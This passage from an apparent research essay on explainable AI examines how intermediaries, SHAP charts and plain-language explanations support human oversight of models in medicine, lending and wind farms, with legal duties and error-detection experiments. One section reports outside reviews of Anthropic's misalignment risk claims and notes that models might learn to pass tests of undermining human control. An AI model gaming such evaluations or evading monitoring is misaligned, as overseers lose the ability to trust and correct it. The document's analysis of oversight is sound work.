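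Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have interpreted a feature's share as the change in the prediction when that feature rises by one unit. In the wind farm example, this would mean that each extra degree of brake temperature adds 0.40 to the risk of failure, so three extra degrees would raise the risk above 1. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, eight of whom had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

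An intermediary who makes such a mistake can express it in clear prose. The engineer who reads it has no chart to check it against, and has less reason to suspect a clear sentence than a confusing plot.

### What clinicians ask for and what developers offer

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about clinical decision support systems. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it within their existing work, and they valued a system that told them something new and relevant to the case. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures, as the students had in their handbooks, and they valued a system for its measured performance.

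Clinicians needed to know different things depending on their role and setting, so a single list of requirements would not have suited them all. They also learned about the systems by trying them out, which gave them a practical understanding that no document had. The study included only 16 people from one country, so it cannot show how common these views are, but the contrast closely matches what the students wrote.

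Drawing on their own interviews and earlier design studies, Nahar and colleagues report that patients and other users tend not to want technical detail, which they don't expect to understand. They would rather know that a model is involved, what data it uses and whether an independent body has audited it.

Better wording would not meet all of the clinicians' needs, since a doctor who understands why a model is wrong may still not know whom to tell. The clinicians left questions of trust and accountability largely to their institutions, but said they had limited legal and organisational support when they were unsure of an output or found an error in it.

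### SHAP charts compared with clinical explanations

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians, tested how doctors respond to an explanation in their own terms. The doctors saw a model's result alone, with a SHAP chart, and with both the chart and a clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order so that it would not influence the comparison.

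They measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the model's:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the model, and 1 means the doctor adopted its estimate. A doctor who starts at 2, sees the model's estimate of 4 and settles on 3 scores 0.5.

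| Group | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (faculty) doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Acceptance rose in all these groups, though the differences among surgical staff were small enough to be due to chance. Usability scores rose from 60 to 69 and then 73 out of 100. The doctors also rated whether they would need a technical person's support to use the system, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average was 2.89 with the result alone and 2.60 with the full explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is disappointing for an organisation that wants to rely less on its specialists.

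The study added the clinical interpretation to the SHAP chart, so it does not show how well the interpretation would work alone. A longer explanation may also persuade people partly because it is longer. More importantly, a higher weight of advice may simply mean more overreliance. This concern is plausible because, in the tests reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), explanations consistently made analysts more confident without improving their performance.

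Some of the benefit may come simply from using words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted the simpler method more, but this preference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether they had seen text or a chart. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, one participant who struggled with SHAP plots asked for more detail or examples because "I usually understand more written text better than plots and schedules".

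*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people are likely to misinterpret explanations that are very easy to understand, even when these are true, because they draw conclusions that the explanations do not support. The loan applicant who assumed that any balance above $14,000 would be enough made this kind of mistake. A good plain-language explanation therefore has to state some of the conclusions that do not follow from it.

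### Training developers

Nahar and colleagues conclude that technical staff should not have to write for users without further training. They suggest that students draft an explanation, receive criticism and revise it, and that classmates write for different readers and compare the results. Students should also meet users, or at least write detailed profiles of them, and try out their explanations on somebody. Medical schools similarly use actors as patients so that future doctors can practise explaining a diagnosis. Language models could provide a first round of criticism.

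The experiments did not test such training, but they do show what it would have to address. In their reflections, participants complained about having to write at an eighth-grade level but rarely mentioned that they didn't know what a patient or nurse would want explained. A course on plain writing would help with the reading level but not with this larger problem. A few participants did write for their readers after the same lectures and in the same amount of time, so engineers can do it. Repeating the experiment with a class that had spent an afternoon in an eye clinic would be a fairly cheap test.

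Training in how to read explanations also matters, and the survey of data scientists suggests that a tutorial is not enough. The improvement with experience is more encouraging, but an organisation short of specialists can't wait several years for it.

### Designing explanations with users

More direct evidence supports involving users in the design. Researchers writing on AIhub, a website about AI research, describe a tool they designed with a domain expert to match papers with suitable peer reviewers. It highlights passages in a submitted paper that resemble passages in the reviewer's profile. In their experiment, it produced better results than either a standard model explanation or no explanation.

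The tool shows people the relevant parts of the input so that they can judge the match for themselves, much as the reference photographs would help a nurse to judge an eye image. This supports the decision directly, but it doesn't explain the model, so someone who wanted to know why the model keeps making a certain mistake would learn nothing from it.

Even modest consultation can help. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (2022) describes a tool for patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. It reports that a first survey of users led to improvements, and that clinicians could not understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) studied scientists and AI developers at work and argues that the two groups should collaborate continuously,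 with support and training in place before anyone introduces explanations.

Consulting a few users does not show what the rest will need. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians rated three types of explanation by how easy they were to understand and to act on. The researchers measured agreement between every pair of clinicians on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and no pair reached 0.4 for any type. Consulting everyone takes time that users may not have, as the developers of the child welfare model found.

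### Teaching users to read explanations

Organisations can also teach domain users to read the charts themselves. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a hospital gave nurses an hour of training on a system that planned their shifts and used SHAP to explain its choices. Afterwards, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the explanations. Those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied (correlation 0.46), though satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to look. The researchers did not test whether the nurses interpreted the charts correctly.

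Heart specialists and other staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* seemed to learn even faster. The labels and units on SHAP charts confused several of them at first, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". After a brief explanation, most described the chart as intuitive. Many also liked that it agreed with their clinical experience. One clinician was pleased to see a blood marker of heart strain at the top because they would have guessed it, but that agreement only makes the chart plausible and doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

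Finding a chart intuitive is weak evidence of understanding it. The data scientists who had tutorials were also confident, but most could not say what the scores meant. Simkute also describes a growing gap between newer professionals, who know more about AI than about their field, and older ones, who know more about their field than about AI. The same lesson is unlikely to suit both.

Before relying on an hour of training, a hospital could check what the training achieved. It could show each nurse a schedule with its explanation, change one shift request and ask the nurse what the system would do next. Trainers could use the wrong answers to decide what to cover in the next session.

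## What a shortage of interpreters does to oversight

A hospital can give every nurse an hour of training, but most organisations still rely on a few people to read explanations. Even if those people read every chart correctly and write clearly, they can explain only a limited number of outputs a day.

### How many errors four intermediaries meet

Suppose a lender's model makes 2,000 predictions a day about loan applicants (all the numbers in this example are invented). The lender employs four intermediaries, and each explains 24 predictions a day, which is one every 20 minutes over eight hours. Together they explain 96 predictions, or 4.8% of the total. To explain every prediction, the lender would need 84 intermediaries.

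If 3% of the predictions are wrong, the model makes 60 errors a day. Intermediaries who pick their cases at random will meet about 3 of them, since 3% of 96 is 2.9. If they can pick from cases where the model is wrong five times as often as usual, 15% of their cases will contain an error, and they will meet about 14. The general rule is

$$\text{share of errors met}=\frac{\text{cases explained}}{\text{all cases}}\times\frac{\text{error rate in explained cases}}{\text{overall error rate}}$$

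which gives 4.8% for random review and 24% for targeted review. The table adds the assumption that 200 of the day's cases carry the fivefold risk.

| Intermediaries | Cases they explain | Errors they meet, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 at random | 3 |
| 4 | 96 of the 200 high-risk cases | 14 |
| 9 | All 200 high-risk cases | 30 |
| 84 | All 2,000 | 60 |

These figures are upper limits on what oversight achieves, because an intermediary can explain a wrong prediction without anyone noticing that it is wrong. This happens fairly often in experiments.

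Targeting takes fewer resources than any other improvement, but it depends on a warning sign that people can see before they know the right answer. For example, the model's confidence might be low, the applicant might be unlike anyone in the training data, or the loan officer might disagree with the model. The lender also has to test the sign on past cases with known outcomes, including cases without the sign. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether cases with the sign are five times as risky as the others or no riskier.

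Low confidence is the obvious sign that a person should step in. Bhatt and colleagues suggest showing a mortgage approver the applicants for whom a model's confidence is low. They also warn that the confidence deep learning models report is often a poor guide to how likely they are to be right, and is unreliable for cases unlike the training data. A hospital would want a model's confidence to be lower for rare diseases than for common ones, but developers find that kind of uncertainty hard to measure.

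Targeted review therefore misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. In the example, 30 of the 60 errors fall among the 1,800 cases with no warning sign, so nine intermediaries who explained every high-risk case would see none of those 30. A cancer model that relies on the hospital's name could give wrong predictions with high confidence at a hospital that appears often in its training data. The lender's records of past errors will also contain few cases where it refused someone who would have repaid, because it can't observe repayments on a loan it never made.

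### Delays, repeated mistakes and lost knowledge

If the loan officers ask for 110 explanations a day and the intermediaries manage 96, the backlog grows by 14 cases a day and reaches 280 after four working weeks, almost three days' work. Officers with applicants waiting will start to decide without an explanation, and some will stop asking. The queue may then shrink, and a manager who looks only at the queue could conclude that four intermediaries are enough. How much the delay matters depends on the decision. An operations engineer can sometimes wait a day before sending a crew up a turbine, but a doctor in an emergency department usually can't.

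A domain user who gets an explanation can correct its facts but not its interpretation of the model. The turbine engineer can tell the monitoring team that a technician has just replaced a sensor, but cannot find out whether the team has misread the SHAP chart. A healthcare participant at the workshop that Bhatt and colleagues organised said that clinicians need to know how a model works and where it fails before they feel comfortable vetoing it. Clinicians may not have time to learn this, and medical schools may not have room to teach it. The participant imagined a new profession of "analytic translators", trained in both medicine and machine learning and comparable to today's radiologists. They would probably make better intermediaries than most, but a hospital would wait years for them, and its other doctors would still depend on their interpretations.

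Knowing that the model is wrong is also of little use to someone who is not allowed to act on it. Another participant, from a civil society organisation, said that front-line officials, such as those who check whether farmers comply with the rules, grew sceptical of the model altogether when they could not override its prediction about an individual.

A small team also repeats its mistakes. At 24 cases a day, one intermediary writes more than 5,000 explanations in a working year. If she misunderstands what a feature's share means, she may pass the error on in thousands of cases. Loan officers who read the charts themselves would probably make more mistakes, but not all the same ones. Two officers who compared their readings might therefore discover an error. Four intermediaries who learned from the same tutorial are less likely to correct one another, but a lender that discovers their mistake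 has only four people to retrain.

When one of the four resigns, coverage falls from 4.8% to 3.6%, and it falls further while the others train a replacement. The person's knowledge is harder to replace. The Dutch intelligence officers had worked out that their model probably misread the times of burglaries, but because the data scientists rejected the finding, a new officer might have had to discover it again. A written log of known faults would preserve such findings, but it would be less good at preserving the judgement of someone who has seen several thousand cases.

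### Responsibility without understanding

In the lender's case, loan officers decide on more than 1,900 applications a day without an explanation from anyone, and they remain answerable for all of them. American doctors are in a similar position. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) discusses an April 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors. Under the policy, "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. The federation accepts that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but it still expects them to interpret the output and justify their decisions.

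According to Ashoo, a physician, a doctor checking an AI-written medical answer must first confirm that its sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, which is quick. She must then judge whether the answer reflects those sources accurately, including their limitations and the patients they excluded, and whether its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits her patient. By then she may have rebuilt the whole argument herself, so Ashoo reasonably asks how much work the AI has saved her. She would still not know why the model produced its answer, because the reasons it gives are also generated text.

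There is a decent case for holding the doctor responsible. Doctors have always answered for decisions based on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not explain, and staff at the bedside would have little reason to object if none of them were responsible. But a laboratory can usually tell the doctor how often its test is wrong, and it answers for running the test properly. A doctor who relies on an intermediary's summary of a model may have neither assurance. Hospitals and developers also have less reason to pay for more interpreters if they expect the doctor to take the blame.

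### What European law requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on organisations. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people for credit or jobs and many that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives an older right to people whose data a company processes.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
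|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Suppliers | Make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and provide clear instructions | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those in products |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Suppliers | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against overreliance, and override or stop it | The same dates |
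| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using the system | Assign oversight to suitable people, monitor the system and, for many stand-alone systems, tell people that it contributes to decisions about them | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using certain stand-alone systems | Explain to an affected person, on request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with some doubt |
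| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the personal data | Give people meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | 25 May 2018 |

The later dates come from an amendment that the European Parliament endorsed on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted on 29 June, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July. It also relaxed Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026). Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level.

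Article 26 remains stricter for high-risk systems, whose overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. A lender therefore could not name a loan officer as overseer if she cannot interpret the output or is not allowed to reject it. It might name the four intermediaries instead. Article 14 requires oversight to be "appropriate and proportionate" but does not require anyone to explain every output. It is unclear whether explaining 4.8% of outputs would be enough, and courts will have few chances to decide before the duties apply.

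The date Article 86 takes effect is also uncertain. The new timetable in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its original date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections, so a lender might argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027. The right also doesn't extend to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a patient whose eye-screening result came from a medical device would usually need another legal basis for an explanation.

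The GDPR right already applies, though mainly to decisions that a computer makes alone. A lender cannot always avoid it by having a person sign off on the decision. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company can therefore fall under the rule because loan officers rely too heavily on the score.

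In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun and Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer asked how the company had reached that result. On 27 February 2025, the Court held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or court, which needs someone who can understand it in order to weigh the two sides' interests.

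The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, so the Court in effect requires some faithfulness as well as clarity. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the same kind that misled the loan applicant with $4,000.

These rights could also exhaust the lender's capacity. If one applicant in twenty asked for an explanation, the four intermediaries would receive 100 requests a day. That is more than they can handle, and they would have no time left for the loan officers. The GDPR normally allows a month to reply, but the backlog would keep growing. In practice, the lender would have to automate most of its replies.

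None of these provisions gives a domain user a personal right to an explanation. Affected persons can demand one, and overseers must be able to interpret the output, but a loan officer who is not an overseer depends on what her employer chooses to provide.

### The same dependence for the most capable models

For the most capable AI models, the public depends on a handful of outside interpreters, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim of a low risk that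 its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked solely from the company's internal report and tended to agree with the claim, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

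That same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic gave up its veto over the six staff members' reports, though it can still require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) confirms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) separately examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration below a factor of two, while its private report called a higher figure plausible. Readers are in much the same position as the Dutch police managers, except that METR tells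 them where the redactions mattered. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no lasting authority over the company. More evaluators would help, but *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills.

### When testing can take the place of understanding

People safely use many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows, because trials have shown they work and regulators watch for side effects. An organisation could oversee a model in the same way, by testing it before use, monitoring its results and commissioning audits. Domain users would need to know when to use the model and how to report a problem, but not how it reached each output. Bhatt and colleagues accept that consistently accurate predictions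 may make explanations unnecessary, but add that people used to a reliable model may overlook its failures.

The lender's numbers support this argument. Random review catches few of the errors but gives a good estimate of how common they are. Over 20 working days, the four intermediaries would examine 1,920 random cases and find about 58 errors, enough to place the error rate within about 0.8 percentage points of 3%. If the rate doubled, they would find about 29 errors in a week instead of 14, and should notice the change. This kind of audit is a much better use of scarce specialists than explaining individual predictions, because it estimates the error rate for all 2,000 daily predictions, while an explanation helps with only one.

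All of this assumes that the reviewers can find out which predictions were wrong. They often can on the wind farm, because a crew that climbs the turbine sees the state of the pad. Testing is also more convincing when there are many similar cases, conditions change slowly and a single error costs little to fix. The lender has many similar cases, but it seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

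Averages can also hide high error rates in small groups. If 2% of applicants belong to a group for which the error rate is 6% instead of 3%, a month's random sample will contain about two errors from that group instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A test can also miss a fault if its data come from the same source as the training data. The cancer model that reads the hospital's name may do well on new scans from the hospitals it was trained on. Scans from other hospitals would expose the fault, and a doctor who saw the name highlighted would give testers a reason to try them.

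Auditors of the most advanced models face a more basic difficulty, because they can verify a claim only after somebody has worked out what would count as evidence for it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the tests.

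Even where testing works, a nurse cannot tell from a 3% error rate whether her patient's result is wrong. The refused applicant also still has a right to an explanation, however accurate the model is on average. The lender therefore still needs some people to explain individual cases, but they can spend a few of their hours on measurement. If the intermediaries chose 84 of their 96 daily cases by warning sign and 12 at random, they would come across about 13 errors a day, compared with 14 if they chose every case by warning sign. After three months, they could use the random cases to estimate the overall error rate, including the model's confident mistakes, to within about 1.2 percentage points.

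## Whether explanations help domain users catch model errors

The lender's intermediaries can explain about 13 wrong predictions a day, but a loan officer who reads the explanations may still accept all of the wrong predictions. To test whether explanations help users catch errors, researchers have to deliberately show people some wrong outputs and count how many they correct.

### How researchers test error detection

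In the standard experiment, people make the same kind of decision alone, with the model's output, and with the output plus an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and choose cases so that the model is wrong on a fixed share of them, often 20% or 40%. They include the output-only condition to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Some experiments use a separate group for each condition. Others take each person through all three conditions on the same case, which requires far fewer participants but gives them a second and third look at the problem.

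Each decision made with the model has one of four outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates following correct advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding correct advice. The first two make up the person's accuracy. If the model is right on a share *a* of the cases,

$$\text{accuracy}=a\times\text{agreement}+(1-a)\times\text{recovery}$$

where agreement is the share of the model's correct outputs that people accept, and recovery is the share of its errors that they replace with the right answer.

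People's overall accuracy can rise even as they catch fewer of a model's errors, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether an explanation improves oversight. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and people accept 80% of its correct outputs and fix 50% of its errors. Their accuracy is 74%. If an explanation leads them to accept 90% of the correct outputs but fix only 20% of the errors, their accuracy rises to 76%.

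An experiment that shows participants only correct outputs cannot test whether explanations help them catch model errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice participants saw was correct, as the researchers acknowledge.

A similar problem arises when the model is much better than the people. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations only in this situation. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model was right 87.0% of the time, and people given the model's advice with explanations were right 74.6% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it improved their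 judgement.

### Two earlier experiments

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model and unaided people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The explanations highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the logic questions. Everyone who had the model's help saw its confidence in each answer, so the experiment tested what an explanation adds to a confidence figure.

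On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation of the answer gave 88%, and explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or logic questions either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations improved people's decisions when the model was right and made them worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, they improved decisions by 5% when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the model's mistakes there were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

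They also tried adding an argument for the second-best answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help hospital clinicians catch model errors in a trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians from 13 US states saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without explanations. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two of the nine came without AI predictions, to set a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023). The explanations were based on images, and the researchers had deliberately biased some of the models.

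Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a normal model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. Explanations ought to help most in this situation, because the clinicians were trained in the field and the model was wrong in a systematic way. However, they were answering a survey rather than treating patients, so they may have taken less care than usual.

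### Trials with professionals in 2025 and 2026

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the new one, much as a clinician might compare a foetus to one she saw at 30 weeks. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a prediction, then with both a prediction and a heat map. The table lists both studies alongside the beer reviews.

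| Who decided | Alone | With the model's output | With output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers judging beer reviews | 82% right | 89% right | 88% right |
| Neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 82.5% right | 87.7% right | 88.5% right |
| Clinicians dating a pregnancy | 23.5 days out | 15.7 days out | 14.3 days out |

Almost all of the improvement came from the output, and the last step was not statistically significant in any row. The sonographers' model was off by only 9.4 days on its own, so they would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates, though they had not trained to estimate age by eye. Individual results also varied widely around the average. With the explanations, one clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, while another dropped from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate, and nothing the researchers knew about the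 clinicians beforehand predicted which ones would.

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Their 125 participants looked for bleeding in 50 head scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The marks reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with a bleed. Yesil (2026) gives further figures in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, taken from the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with marked scans as without AI. Someone who was right on 80% of scans alone would be right on about 88% with that help. This comparison includes the benefit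 of the prediction, so it overstates what the marks contributed.

The title's claim that underreliance does more harm than overreliance also needs some caution, because the AI was right on 80% of the scans. Participants therefore had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. The trial is good evidence that marks help doctors accept a correct finding, which matters for patients with a bleed, but it doesn't show that marks help doctors catch a wrong one.

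The contrast between experts and others was sharper in a study of skin disease diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model raised lay people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. The physicians resisted wrong advice better and did best with no explanation. Both groups relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view, so a clinic could reasonably ask doctors to record a first diagnosis before the software shows anything.

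The form of an explanation matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that the radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) also reports a positive result, so explanations do sometimes help experts.

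The systematic review comes closest to an overall assessment, but it does not pool results as a meta-analysis would. It rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey of clinicians' opinions, and another tested non-experts.

### Ratings of trust and usefulness

Asking users whether explanations help is much easier than measuring their decisions, but their answers can mislead. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 63% of people answering the logic questions rated the AI's help as useful when it came with the most elaborate explanations, compared with 45% when they saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate, but a company that had run only the survey would have chosen the explanations.

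In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists who tried simulated cancer-staging tools were more willing to adopt any of the explained versions than an unexplained one. Adoption matters because a tool can only catch errors if people use it, but willingness to adopt a tool doesn't show how many errors it would catch.

Users' helpfulness ratings sometimes reflect whether explanations improve their decisions. Among the ten clinicians dating pregnancies, those who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between helpfulness and change in error was −0.74). But a hospital would have to measure decisions as well before relying on the ratings, and those measurements would make the ratings largely unnecessary.

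Self-reported confidence is also an unreliable measure of whether explanations help. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes was missing. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a heat map or an explanation in prose. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was about 34% both before and after they saw the explanation.

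### A fluent explanation compared with a confidence figure

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group had no AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a prose explanation, a heat map, or the probability that the model gave each option. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

The students who read a prose explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, and those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. In numbers, that is 13 and 30 out of 80. The readers of prose accepted more of the correct answers (84.2% against 75.8%), so the gap in overall accuracy was small:

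$$0.6\times0.842+0.4\times0.162=0.570$$
$$0.6\times0.758+0.4\times0.375=0.605$$

The AI alone scored 0.60, so neither group gained much by thinking about its answers.

The difference in recovery across the four groups with AI just missed statistical significance (p = .055). If the type of support made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eighteen, while the usual threshold is one in twenty. With groups of 20, this result justifies a larger experiment but is weak grounds for redesigning a hospital's software.

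The researchers changed their conclusions accordingly. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from errors and that probabilities were significantly better. They reported a highly significant difference in recovery, but gave the same test statistic as for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describes the probabilities as only "descriptively" best on the puzzles and concludes that no form of support was best throughout.

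In a third experiment, 80 students answered LSAT questions. Those who read prose explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the model's answer and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. Students who read explanations also had the highest recovery rate, at 47.5%, but the recovery and accuracy tests again have identical statistics, so the gain in accuracy is the safer finding. The probabilities were of little use because the model often gave its wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

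### Telling people how reliable the model is on similar cases

A system can tell people how often the model has been right on similar cases, instead of showing them the model's own confidence figure. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared reporting this track record with other ways of communicating reliability, in a study of 272 people who guessed from census records whether someone earned more than $80,000.

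The researchers trained a model that was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree to predict where that model goes wrong, and used the tree's branches to group similar people. Each of five groups of participants saw something different. Participants might see, for example, that the AI had an accuracy of 82.5% "for similar individuals".

| What participants saw | Average share right |
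|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Showing participants the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve their performance compared with having no AI, but showing its accuracy on similar people or its confidence figure did, by about two more correct answers out of 40. The comparison is somewhat weakened because the researchers collected the group without AI separately and did not assign participants to it at random. Participants in the groups that improved did not report understanding the AI any better, so a survey would have missed this benefit.

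In the same study, the researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the signal was low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. A low signal of either kind cut the odds that people would follow the AI's wrong prediction by roughly 40 to 45%, compared with seeing the prediction alone. When the signal was high, the confidence figure multiplied those odds by 2.8 and the accuracy on similar people by 1.9. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), in which much the same team applies the results to physicians, describes accuracy on similar people as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. That is hard to reconcile with these figures. At best it did less harm than the confidence figure, and the difference was not significant.

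Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which probably helped them use the signals. Most domain users wait much longer to find out. It would also be hard to calculate accuracy on similar cases at a wind farm, because brake pads fail so rarely.

### When checking is worth the effort

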